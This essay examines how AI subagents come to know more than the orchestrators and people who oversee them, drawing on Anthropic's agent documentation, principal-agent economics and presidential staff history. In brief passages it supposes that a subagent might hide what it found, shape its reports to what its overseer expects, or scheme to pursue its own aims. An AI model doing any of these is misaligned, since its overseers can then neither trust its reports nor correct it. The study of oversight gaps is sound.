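# When AI subagents know more than their overseers, with lessons from presidential staffs and bureaucracies

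## What does it mean for an AI subordinate to hold more context than its overseer?

An AI agent is a language model that follows instructions by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web search or a file reader, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers now often build systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, starts other agents, called subagents, to work on them, and combines their answers. A subagent may read hundreds of pages and send back a few paragraphs, which its overseer then has to act on.

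The overseer is whoever must direct, check and correct the work. It may be a person or another AI agent, and often there are both, one above the other. The overseer usually knows less about the job than the subordinate who did it. The context gap is the task-relevant information that the subordinate has and the overseer lacks.

Context here means everything an agent has available when it decides, including instructions, documents, tool results and its own earlier reasoning. It has to fit into a window of limited size, measured in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives the limit as one million tokens for most recent models and 200,000 for the others. Two agents that run on the same model learned the same things in training, so if one knows more about a job, the difference is in the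 context.

### One delegation, from brief to report

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents every step of delegation. The orchestrator writes a brief, a message that summarizes the part of the task it is handing over. The subagent starts with a fresh context that contains its own standing instructions, the brief, and usually the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the files the orchestrator has already read. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's toolkit face the same limit. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* advises them to include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in the brief, since the orchestrator passes nothing else down.

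Subagents also lack context that their overseer has, and a thin brief makes this gap worse. When Anthropic's engineers built a research tool in 2025, they first let the lead agent give short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers then taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

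As the subagent searches, reads, runs commands and follows some dead ends, all of that accumulates in its own context. Claude Code saves the full record, called the trace, in a separate file. The orchestrator receives only the final message, which is the subagent's report. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. These figures are a rule of thumb from the company's engineers, not measurements.

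Before the orchestrator reads the report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings. A header also states that instructions inside the report carry no authority from the user. Neither measure checks whether the report is complete.

The orchestrator may condense the report a second time in its answer to the user, and Anthropic notes that a developer who wants to keep the subagent's own words has to ask for that. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also waits for all its subagents and returns one consolidated response. In June 2026 Anthropic let subagents start subagents of their own, up to five levels deep, though the default limit is now three. A fact found at the third level has to pass through four summaries to reach the user.

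The traces stay on the user's disk for 30 days by default, and she can open them. The context she lacks is in the traces she has not read, and in practice she will not read most of them.

### Five contract readers and a missing page

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI agent which supplier contracts her company can leave early, and at what cost. The agent acts as orchestrator and divides the contracts among five subagents. Each subagent reads 60,000 tokens, roughly 45,000 words, and returns a 1,000-token report. The orchestrator reads the five reports and gives the manager a 400-token note, about 300 words.

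The subagents have read 300,000 tokens between them. The orchestrator has seen 5,000, or about 1.7% of that volume. The manager has seen 400, about 0.13%.

One of the subagents noticed that a contract skips from page 11 to page 13, but it answered from the pages it had. Page 12 might be blank, or it might set the penalty for leaving early. Saying that the page is missing would take about fifteen tokens, so there is room for it in both the subagent's report and the orchestrator's note to the manager. But first the subagent and then the orchestrator must decide that it is worth mentioning. If either leaves it out, the manager gets an answer that shows no sign of the gap and has no reason to ask about page 12.

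The percentages measure the volume of text, not how much useful context the manager lacks. Most of the 300,000 tokens are boilerplate she doesn't need to read. A 400-token note that mentions the missing page could give her almost everything she needs. A 4,000-token note that omits the page could leave her worse off because it looks more thorough. How much useful context real agents lose in such hand-offs has to be measured directly.

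The orchestrator is both the subagents' overseer and the manager's gatekeeper. It has to judge the subagents' work from a sixtieth of the material, and it decides what information reaches the manager, who makes the decision. If it oversees badly, say by accepting a report that ought to have raised a question, the manager's main source on the matter is a note that the orchestrator itself wrote.

### How the gap changes on longer jobs

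The contract job takes a single pass, but agents that work for hours run into the limit of the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that a developer can choose to keep the most recent turns word for word. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops tool output that seems redundant. A missing page is a fair example of the "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later" that Anthropic's engineers warn aggressive compaction can lose.

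Both orchestrators and subagents can lose detail through compaction. An orchestrator that compacts may lose the wording of the reports it received, and so may no longer be able to compare them with anything. A subagent that compacts before it reports is writing a summary of a summary. This narrows the gap between them, because the subagent has lost the detail too, but it leaves the orchestrator no better informed. The trace may still hold the detail, but what the agent carries forward can be harder to inspect. OpenAI, for example, encrypts the compacted item and describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

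Resumed sessions, by contrast, can widen the gap in context between a subagent and its orchestrator. In Claude Code, an orchestrator can send a finished subagent back to work with its full history of tool calls, results and reasoning. Suppose one of the contract readers goes through three rounds of 60,000 tokens. It has then read 180,000 tokens, while the orchestrator has 3,000 tokens of its reports. Resuming also gives the orchestrator an easy way to narrow the gap, since it can ask the subagent whether anything about the files looked odd, but it has to think of asking. A subagent with the messaging tool can also resume another agent itself. In an interactive session, the resumed agent then returns its result to that subagent, not directly to the main conversation.

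Some of a subagent's information predates its current job. Anthropic lets developers give a subagent a memory directory that persists across conversations, and Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the directory's main file each time the subagent starts. An orchestrator that started this morning may be directing a code reviewer that has months of notes on the project. If the developer puts the directory under version control, other people and their agents can share it.

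Shared stores also let subagents pass information to each other. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent writes down its result when it finishes and other agents fetch it only when they need it. This saves context and lets one subagent build on another's finding without the overseer having read it.

In Claude Code, a fork is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, which removes the downward gap, so it needs no long brief. It still returns only its final result. By the end, it has all the context the orchestrator had when the fork began, plus whatever it found.

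### Context, ability and goals

A subordinate can hold more context than its overseer without being more capable. The research system that Anthropic described in 2025 used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents, so the weaker models were the ones that had read the sources.

One way to tell a gap in context from a gap in ability is to imagine giving the overseer the full trace and enough time to read it. If the orchestrator reaches the jump from page 11 to page 13 and sees at once that the manager must hear about it, it lacked only context. If it reads the passage and still doesn't understand why a missing page matters in a contract, it lacks ability, and more reading won't help. In a conflict of goals, the subagent understands that the missing page matters but doesn't mention it, perhaps because it learned in training that tidy answers score better.

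These problems make each other worse, since an agent with bad aims can do far more harm when nobody sees its work. But a context gap does damage even when no one's aims conflict. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, imagines a request for a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent misunderstands its task and builds a moving background that looks like Super Mario. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine these two mistaken pieces, even though every agent was trying to help.

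Yan argues that copying the original request to both subagents does not fix this, because the meaning of a request usually depends on a longer conversation and on what the orchestrator learned while dividing the task. Even with all of that context, neither subagent can see what the other is doing, and the bird and the background come out in different styles because each action involves small decisions that no one wrote down. He advised sharing full traces between agents and, by default, ruling out designs that don't. In practice that meant one agent working in one continuous context. For very long tasks he would add a model that compresses the history, but he admits this is hard to get right, and it brings back the losses of compaction.

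### Why developers want a gap

One way to avoid the risks of partial sharing is to send every trace to the orchestrator. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes doing this by accident in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026). Four subagents were working on one codebase, and the orchestrator suggested checking on them. The tool it used fetched one subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the main conversation, and a second check did the same.

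Garg argues that the price of those tokens mattered less than their effect on the orchestrator's context. The text stayed there, was included in every later turn and competed for the model's attention with more important material. Only the orchestrator builds up an understanding of the whole job, while failed attempts and repeated file reads are supposed to stay with the subagents and disappear. On this view, a subagent is useful more for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context than for the time it saves. Garg calls this a belief, not a measurement, and he had no exact token counts. His suspicion that the status checks used more tokens than all the duplicated reading came from the orchestrator, so on that point he too was relying on a subordinate's account of its own work.

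The general effect is better established. Models recall information less accurately as the context fills up, which developers call context rot, and OpenAI's *Subagents* gives this as a reason to keep test logs and exploration notes out of the main conversation. Whether isolating work in subagents improves results depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with several multi-agent designs, all using the same underlying model. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, where later steps depend heavily on earlier ones, the single agent solved 76.7%, against 67% to 71% for three existing multi-agent methods. On a set of everyday assistant tasks that are easier to divide into separate parts, the single agent scored 53.6, while the researchers' own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts that the work can be separated cleanly, scored 71.8. Reading five batches of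 contracts looks like the second kind of task, unless a clause in one batch refers to a contract in another.

Yan's view has also shifted. *Multi-Agents* (Yan 2026) reports that Cognition now runs manager agents that direct child agents, though he still thinks such systems work best when only one agent at a time writes the code. Most of the difficulties he lists are gaps in context. Managers act as though they and their children have the same information when they don't, and children do not by default report discoveries that other children could use. He also found that Cognition's review agent catches more problems when it has not seen the coding agent's context, partly because it has less text to read and partly because it does not start from the coding agent's assumptions.

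*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the most general argument that delegation brings an information gap. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates to another who knows more and may want something different. Here the principal can be a person or an orchestrator. Subagents receive task-specific information that does not automatically reach the principal. Observing everything would also take a lot of work, because someone would have to expose every tool call, document and line of reasoning, and the principal would have to process it all. A human principal is limited largely by time, and delegation is pointless once checking takes longer than doing the task. An AI principal is less limited by time, but its context window is finite and it loses track of information in long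 contexts. The principal therefore makes decisions without having observed all the relevant information.

When the agent's goals also conflict with the principal's, the result is agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets. Economists distinguish hidden action, where the agent does something the principal cannot see, from hidden information, where the agent conceals what kind of agent it is. Rauba and colleagues argue that scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, can take either form. They consider the information gap harmless if reports are truthful and incentives are fully aligned. The Flappy Bird case suggests that this is too optimistic. An honest subagent can leave out page 12 because nobody told it what the manager was worried about.

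They also address the objection that the gap is temporary because better technology will let an overseer watch everything its subagents do. They reply that models do part of their computing in internal states that no one can reliably interpret, so even complete access would not reveal an agent's intentions. Even if the gap is not fundamental, they say, it will persist because monitoring takes resources; if it took none, there would be little reason to delegate.

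The cost argument is the better of the two, though it is slightly overstated. The point about internal states has no bearing on page 12, which the subagent may have noted in plain words in its trace. The window limit is also weaker than it sounds, since 300,000 tokens of contracts fit comfortably into a window of a million, so the orchestrator could read them all itself. People would still delegate even if monitoring subagents used no extra tokens, because subagents work in parallel. Anthropic reports that running searches side by side cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But multi-agent systems already used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat in Anthropic's 2025 figures, and an orchestrator that reread everything would use still more and suffer the context rot it had delegated to avoid. Better technology can therefore make the gap in context smaller and easier to bridge,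 but it does not remove the reasons for having one.

Presidents have long faced a version of this problem. A president cannot read everything the departments and intelligence agencies read, so officials condense it, a senior aide condenses it again, and a chief of staff decides which papers and people reach the president. Much like an orchestrator, the chief of staff supervises those below and filters information for the one above. The comparison is useful because historians can often find out later what the staff knew and what the president was told, and because several presidents tried to narrow the gap. It is limited because aides have careers, rivals and opinions about policy, and can resign or talk to a newspaper, whereas a subagent may exist for ten minutes and have no stake in the outcome. An AI overseer also has an advantage, since it can open a file and replay, step by step, what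 a subagent read before writing its report, which no president could do with an aide.

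## What does theory predict when the better-informed party writes the report?

The classic account of officials who know more than their masters is *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968) by the German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920. Weber wrote that the political master always meets the trained official as a "dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a parliament, an elected president or a king. He thought an absolute monarch was in some ways the weakest master, because his officials are his only source of information, while a constitutional king also hears public criticism of what they do. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

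Officials can have this advantage without hiding anything, but Weber thought they also keep far more secret than diplomacy or military planning requires, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament as long as its ignorance suits them. Later writers mostly studied deliberate concealment separately from information lost without any intent to hide it. The difference matters in practice because a control that deters concealment may do nothing when an honest subordinate leaves out something that seemed unimportant.

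### What honest subordinates lose

In *Organizations* (1958), the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon named the honest kind of loss "uncertainty absorption". It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Suppose a contract reader sees every page except the missing one and reports that the company can leave on 60 days' notice. That may well be true, but the orchestrator cannot tell whether the conclusion is based on the whole contract or most of it, so it has to go by how much it trusts the reader. The reader has then in effect made the decision, whether or not it meant to.

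Every organization needs some of this, since otherwise the person at the top would have to do everyone's reading. The problem grows when conclusions rest on other conclusions. In an example from Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering*, a marketing team forms an opinion and summarizes it for a manager, who summarizes it again for a vice-president. Two works from 1967 treat such losses as cumulative. Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, studied what officials leave out as reports go up, and the economist Oliver Williamson studied how much of a chief's intention survives on the way down.

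If each layer of summary keeps a share r of what matters, n layers keep r to the power n. With r at 0.8, one layer keeps 80%, two keep 64%, three keep 51% and four keep 41%. In Claude Code, four summaries separate a third-level subagent from the user. For 80% to get through all four, each would have to keep almost 95%. Removing one of the four layers helps about as much as raising the share each layer keeps from 80% to 85%.

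This calculation assumes that each layer drops a fresh, random fifth of whatever reaches it, which real layers don't do. If every layer has the same idea of what is important, a fact that survives the first cut will probably survive the others, and the share of facts that reaches the top stays closer to 80% than to 41%. This helps facts that look important, but a missing page that looks trivial to the first reader is lost there, and a second reader built on the same model would probably have dropped it too. Length limits can cause more loss than the formula suggests, since an orchestrator that has to fit five reports into one short note keeps less of each. Adding a second, independent route to the top with the same 41% chance of delivering a fact raises the chance that it arrives to about 65%. Two subagents with the same model and brief are not independent, though, and will miss many of the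 same things.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, measure the loss without assuming independence. They compare the probabilities an ideal reasoner would give for the right answer after seeing the original evidence with those it would give after seeing only the message. If the forecasts are scored with a logarithmic rule, the average penalty for relying on the message equals the information about the answer that the evidence contains but the message omits. These penalties add up along a chain of messages, and none can be negative, so a later layer cannot recover what an earlier one dropped unless it sees something new. A penalty can be zero if the message keeps everything that bears on the decision.

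Ao and colleagues also prove that a network of agents can never do better than a single ideal decision maker who sees all the same evidence. An ideal decision maker can read any amount of text without losing track of it, but real models suffer from context rot. The theorem is therefore compatible with Yuan and colleagues' finding that delegation sometimes beats a single agent.

In their experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly when it worked alone. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with a chain of two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is slightly worse than guessing among four options. The set-up was harsh, because the experimenters told the first agent to analyze the question without answering it and never showed the question to the later agents. The similar results for two and three agents are also hard to reconcile with a fixed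 share being lost at every hand-off.

In a variant of the experiment that bears on uncertainty absorption, the first agent passed on four numbers, its probabilities for the four answers. A chain of three agents scored 75.2% this way, while a chain that passed prose scored 58.1% on the same 50 questions. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to the format of the message, but the agent that sent numbers was also free to answer the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the format. The result still suggests that agents can pass on a conclusion quite well if they also pass on how uncertain it is.

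They also derive a rule that a person should be called in when the expected loss from acting on the information at hand exceeds the cost of the review. The rule is sensible, but it can use only the information that has reached the last stage. If the doubts were dropped two layers down, a risky contract looks safe and nobody calls the manager.

### What a biased subordinate will reveal

Everyone in these cases wants the same outcome. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the standard model of a report from someone who wants a different one. Suppose an agency head has to decide what share of a budget to give a programme. The right share, called the state, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only her subordinate knows it. Her loss is the squared distance between her decision and the state. He wants the decision to be higher than the state by an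 amount b, his bias, and his loss is the squared distance from that higher point. He can say anything without penalty, she cannot check it, and both know b.

He cannot credibly tell her the exact state. Suppose b is 0.05 and the state is 0.40, so he wants her to choose 0.45. If she believed exact figures, he would report 0.45. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.05, so he would report 0.50, and so on until she could learn nothing from exact figures.

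Vague reports can still be believable. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the subordinate in effect reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. At the border between two intervals, he must be indifferent between the decisions that the two messages would lead to, or he would shade his report. Because he leans upward, each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it. At most N intervals fit between 0 and 1, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.05, that expression equals 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three.

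The borders are then at 0.133 and 0.467, and the subordinate in effect says "low", "middle" or "high". The agency head answers with the midpoint of that interval, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. The lower border is at 0.133 because a subordinate who sees that state wants 0.183. This is exactly halfway between 0.067 and 0.300, so he has no reason to prefer "low" to "middle" or the reverse.

The top interval covers more than half of the range, so he is least informative when he says that the programme deserves a lot of money, which he is always inclined to say.

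The average losses under different arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement, with b = 0.05 | Overseer's loss | Subordinate's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report; she picks 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Three-message report | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| The subordinate decides | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Exact, truthful report | 0 | 0.0025 |

A biased report is much better than none. But his bias also hurts the subordinate, whose loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025 if he could commit to telling the exact truth. He can't, because once he knows the state he will want to shade his report, and his overseer knows that.

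Other equilibria are worse, including one where she ignores everything he says and he has no reason to say anything meaningful. Under further assumptions, which this example meets, Crawford and Sobel show that the equilibrium with the most intervals is the best for both sides on average, and that the overseer does better in it as their preferences become more alike. For instance, when b is 0.01, the equilibrium can have seven intervals, and her loss drops to about 0.003.

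### Why a sensible overseer may become a rubber stamp

In the third row of the table, the agency head loses 0.016 if she listens to the report and decides for herself, but only 0.0025 if she lets the subordinate decide and never interferes. The subordinate uses everything he knows when he has the final say, though he overshoots by 0.05. If she decides instead, he keeps his report vague, and her loss from the vagueness is about six times her loss from the overshoot.

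*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows more generally that an overseer does better to delegate a decision than to ask for a report, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control. In the budget example, delegating is better whenever his report could have given her any information. She should take the decision back only if b is above about 0.29, when his reports are uninformative and she has to decide without knowing what he knows.

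Dessein finds that a superior who lets a subordinate propose decisions but keeps a veto is usually worse off than if she gave up the veto, unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. This is because the subordinate will shape proposals to get past the veto.

How much the outcome differs between asking a subordinate for a report and delegating to him depends on the kind of decision. If a manager can only sign a deal or refuse it, her subordinate needs to say only "sign" or "refuse". If she always follows his advice, the outcome is the same as if she had delegated the decision.

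Building on Weber, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, an overseer and a subordinate look for a good project among several, some of which would be disastrous. The more effort either puts in, the more likely they are to find out what the projects are worth. If the overseer finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he has real authority. The overseer approves his recommendation because it is worth something to her on average, while a blind choice could be disastrous.

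Suppose she is informed 20% of the time and he is informed 90% of the time, and his favourite project gives her on average 80% of what her own favourite would. She makes an informed choice in 20% of cases and rubber-stamps his proposal in 72%. In the other 8%, neither is informed, so nothing happens. Before subtracting anything for her effort, she gets 77.6% of the best possible result. If she gave him the right to decide and both put in the same effort, she would get 74%. The right to overrule him is worth less than four percentage points to her because she so rarely knows enough to use it.

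In this model, real authority shifts to subordinates when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before any of them can step in. Aghion and Tirole mention outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

The model also predicts that a subordinate will sometimes withhold information that would make it easier for the overseer to investigate for herself. If he shares it, she is more likely to choose her own favourite project, which gives him only a fraction of the benefit he would get from his. If he stays silent and is well informed, he will probably get his way. He therefore stays silent when his chance of being informed is greater than that fraction, for example when the chance is 90% and the fraction is 80%. He would not have this reason to withhold the information if she could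 not overrule him.

The paper mentions a partial solution only in a footnote. If the overseer knows that some options would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows evidence that rules them out. The purchasing manager could do something similar by refusing to count any contract as safe to leave until the report confirms that all its pages were there, but she would have to know that missing pages were a risk.

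The overseers in these two theories become rubber stamps for different reasons. Dessein's overseer deliberately gives up control because her subordinate's knowledge is worth more to her than making the final decision, and she has to be able to keep her promise not to interfere. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the overseer keeps her authority but still approves almost everything.

### Going around the subordinate, or watching him work

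An overseer who doesn't want to be a rubber stamp can try to learn more by consulting a second source or monitoring more closely, though in theory either remedy can make matters worse. A second source can help uncover hidden information, such as whether a contract reader noticed the jump in page numbers, and closer monitoring can help uncover hidden action, such as whether the reader opened every file.

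Rulers have long bypassed their own officials. Weber mentions Persia, where telegraph officials had orders to report events in the provinces directly to the Shah rather than through the local authorities. *Stovepiping* (Gailmard and Patty 2013) models this kind of bypass. A subordinate can censor what reaches the overseer, but the overseer can also get unfiltered, lower-quality information from an outsider.

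The bypass can make the subordinate pass on more information because the outsider's information is worse than his. For example, a deputy might know that a programme is failing in one region, while a junior analyst's patchy figures suggest that it is failing everywhere. The deputy would rather say nothing, but if the analyst's figures reach the minister, she may cancel the whole programme. That gives him a reason to tell her the full picture. He would not have this reason if the analyst's figures were as good as his, because there would be nothing to correct.

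The subordinate may also respond by destroying information, so that there is no basis for changing the policy. The deputy could end the survey that produces the figures, leaving both him and the analyst with nothing to report. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a bypass can help or hurt the overseer, depending partly on what she and the outsider want and how likely the outsider is to have the information. The record of presidents and agencies is a better guide than theory alone to whether such channels work.

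In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes observing an expert's action from observing its consequence, and finds that observing the action can hurt the overseer. His expert doesn't slack off or care which action he takes, but he wants to look able so that he can keep his job. By contrast, in the classic models of employment, where the worry is that a worker will slack off, an extra signal about what he did can never hurt the employer.

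In an invented example, a fund manager picks one of two assets, A or B, each month. Only one of them will do well, and each is equally likely to be that one. Half of all managers are able and half are weak. When A is going to do well, able managers foresee it 90% of the time and weak ones 40%. When B is going to do well, both kinds foresee it 70% of the time.

If investors see only whether a manager picked the winner, he does best to follow his own judgment. Able managers are then right 80% of the time and weak ones 55%, or 67.5% on average, and over time investors can tell from the results who is good. If investors also see which option he picked, he does best to pick A, whatever he thinks. Picking A makes him look able in months when A wins. It doesn't hurt him in months when B wins, because able and weak managers following their own judgment pick A equally often in those months. Every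 manager therefore picks A every month and is right half of the time, and investors can no longer tell good managers from bad ones.

In the 2002 working version of the paper, Prat derives the exact condition for this kind of conformity. Roughly, one of an expert's possible private conclusions has to be a much stronger sign of ability than the others. He also finds that watching an expert's actions is less risky when the overseer is more likely to see the consequences, because the expert then has more to lose by pretending. He uses the theory to interpret secrecy rules, such as the exemption of pre-decision papers from many freedom-of-information laws.

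The working version also describes a related model by Canice Prendergast, in which a subordinate has some idea of what his boss already believes and bends his report toward it. An orchestrator's brief can similarly reveal its expectations to a subagent, which may partly explain why Yan's review agent did better without the coding agent's context.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents?

The results about information lost in honest reporting apply most easily to AI subagents. They require only that a report leaves out some of what it is based on and that a later stage depends on the report, and both are true of subagents. The results about real authority apply nearly as well, because an orchestrator that has read a sixtieth of the material will mostly approve what it receives, whether or not any subagent wants power.

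The budget model requires much stronger assumptions. The subordinate must have a stable preference, the overseer must know how large it is, and the subordinate must adjust his words to how she will read them. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI agents can plausibly have goals of their own, but they did not test whether a subagent is biased in the same direction from one job to the next. Even a consistent bias would not be enough for the model to apply. Suppose training has made a subagent overstate every figure by 0.05, and it keeps doing so after the orchestrator starts to discount its reports. The orchestrator can subtract 0.05 and lose nothing, whereas it would lose 0.016 with a strategic subordinate who had the same bias.

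If an agent's bias varies at random, 0.05 too high on one job and 0.05 too low on the next, the orchestrator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. But even if the orchestrator takes the figures at face value, the average loss is 0.0025, far less than in the strategic case. So for numerical estimates, an AI agent with no stable bias is a smaller problem than an official who has one. This doesn't extend to omissions, because the orchestrator can't correct for information it doesn't know is missing.

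This also weakens Dessein's argument for delegation. A developer can make a promise not to interfere more credible than a president can, by building a system in which the orchestrator cannot change a subagent's decision. But the promise helps the overseer only if the subagent would otherwise have made its report vague. If the subagent would report the same way regardless, the overseer gives up control for no benefit.

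An adviser can have reason to report strategically even when he shares the decision maker's goals. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study a case in which the two start from different beliefs about the world. The more their beliefs differ, the harder the adviser works to find evidence and the less of it he reveals, because he wants to persuade the decision maker of his view. Two AI agents built on different models, or given different standing instructions, might also start from different beliefs. Whether they would then select evidence to persuade is an empirical question.

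The assumption that nobody can check a report is doubtful for AI agents. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, where messages take no effort to send and cannot be checked, as in the budget model, with older models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A subagent's report falls between the two, since it can contain false statements, but the orchestrator can compare them with the trace if it is willing to use the tokens. When lying is impossible, an overseer can often get full disclosure by assuming the worst about anything left out. That works only if she knows there was something to report, unlike the manager who has never heard of page 12 and so doesn't notice that the report omits it.

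The motives in the other models are also a poor match for a subagent that exists for ten minutes. It has no job to keep, so Prat's mechanism should have little effect during the task itself. It also has no leisure to protect, so there is little reason to expect Aghion and Tirole's result that close supervision discourages effort. Training might substitute for the wish to keep a job. If developers reward traces that look like a competent agent's work, a model could learn to produce them whatever it finds, much as the fund managers learned to buy A. Prat's result on consequences would then favour rewarding outcomes that someone can check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

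Developers can test which of these cases applies to a particular model. They can give a subagent the same contracts a thousand times, remove page 12 in half of the runs, and count how often the report mentions the missing page. They can then repeat the test, changing only the brief to say that the orchestrator will discount the report or read the trace. If the reports stay the same, the subagent has a habit that an overseer can measure and partly correct for. If the reports change with what the subagent expects the orchestrator to do, the strategic models begin to apply.

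## How have presidents' staffs filtered what presidents knew?

Two officials do most of the filtering in the White House. The chief of staff directs the president's staff and decides who gets into the Oval Office. The staff secretary handles the documents that go in and out. Together they control what the president reads and when, and often the short summaries he gets of those documents.

### The inbox and the door

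*The Office of the Staff Secretary*, by Tenpas and Hult, calls the staff secretary's job the last real checkpoint before a paper reaches the president. Jerry Jones, who held the job under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, said that a policy office usually sent in a memo that recommended a decision and set out four or five choices. The staff secretary chose which other officials should see it, and Jones thought he had almost total authority over that list. He gave them a couple of days to reply, then wrote a cover note listing who had commented and which choice each preferred. Nixon hated decision memos longer than a page and wanted only a few sentences on the cover.

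Another former staff secretary recalled condensing six or seven pages onto a six-by-nine-inch sheet. A president who reads only the sheet learns that the budget director objects, but may not learn how sure the director is or which figure he doubts. Uncertainty absorption happens this way every day, even when nobody has a motive for it.

The timing of a paper could also affect how closely the president engaged with it. James Cicconi, staff secretary to George H. W. Bush, once had an excellent but long memo on strategy for the Middle East peace talks. He learned that Bush would read and understand a paper like that if he got it during the week, but if Cicconi sent it to Camp David for the weekend, it came back with extensive margin notes and sometimes a memo from Bush in reply.

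The job has some protections against bias. If the author of a memo ignored a critic's comment, Cicconi would ask why, and he could overrule the author. Jones said his task was to kill bad ideas by sending each one to its "natural enemies" elsewhere in the government. But at least under Bush, some national security papers went to the president through his national security adviser and skipped most of these checks.

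The chief of staff has wider powers. Cohen and Walcott's *The Office of the Chief of Staff* says the chief reviews the president's schedule, briefings and speeches, and needs to know what visitors tell the president. James Baker, who served Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, wanted to prevent what he called "oh-by-the-way decisions", which a president makes on the spot when someone lobbies him at the end of a meeting. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief, had a similar worry about what he called end-running, which Smithsonian Magazine's *How White House Chiefs of Staff Help Govern* explains as a private meeting between the president and someone with an agenda. Leon Panetta, one of Bill Clinton's chiefs, made many decisions himself and briefed Clinton on the important ones.

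Almost all the former officials whom Cohen and Walcott cite think a chief of staff should be an honest broker who presents every serious view fairly, whatever his own opinion. But presidents also ask their chiefs for advice, and the two roles can conflict.

Access to the president doesn't guarantee candour either. One former chief of staff described people who said they would tell the president he was making the dumbest mistake they had ever seen, then flattered him and came out convinced they had been blunt. No rule about access can fix this filtering, because the visitors do it themselves.

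### Why presidents need a gatekeeper and suffer from a bad one

Gerald Ford, reacting against Watergate, tried to manage without a chief of staff but gave up after a year. Jimmy Carter tried the same for two years. Pfiffner (1993), in *The President's Chief of Staff*, concludes that presidents can no longer realistically do without one. The White House staff had grown to more than 500 people, and cabinet secretaries, who are rivals, will not let one of their own settle disputes among them. A president who tries to manage the staff and settle these disputes himself is overwhelmed by detail.

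Pfiffner also argues that a domineering chief of staff will almost certainly cause trouble. He bases this on the records of four men, who all resigned under some degree of pressure.

Cabinet members officially had direct access to Dwight Eisenhower, but in practice his aide Sherman Adams usually decided which people and papers reached him. Adams once explained that people with important enough business got in, and "I knew the difference." His successor, Jerry Persons, let in more people and gave Eisenhower more detail, which suggests that some of the earlier restrictions were Adams's own doing.

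Haldeman ran what he called a "zero defects system", in which the staff had to work through every option before an issue reached Nixon. When cabinet secretaries did get a meeting, Haldeman sat in and took notes, and the staff had often settled the outcome beforehand by how they presented the agenda to Nixon. The isolation suited Nixon, who disliked arguing with colleagues and preferred to decide alone from memoranda. Pfiffner thinks the staff system reflected and reinforced the worst in Nixon, but he does not blame it for Watergate.

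The clearest evidence of how staff affect what a president knows comes from Reagan's White House, because the president stayed the same while the staff changed. In the first term, chief of staff James Baker shared access to Reagan with senior aides Edwin Meese and Michael Deaver, and the staff could not keep their quarrels from him. Richard Darman, who controlled the paper flow, said that Reagan "learned much more about reality" by watching them. Donald Regan took over as chief of staff in 1985 and tried to end the conflict and the leaks that came with it. He controlled visitors, papers, appointments and phone calls, and he brought aides so meek that colleagues called them "the Mice". Reagan rarely looked for alternatives himself, and Pfiffner suggests that when the arguments stopped reaching him, he lost his main way of learning that a problem was complicated.

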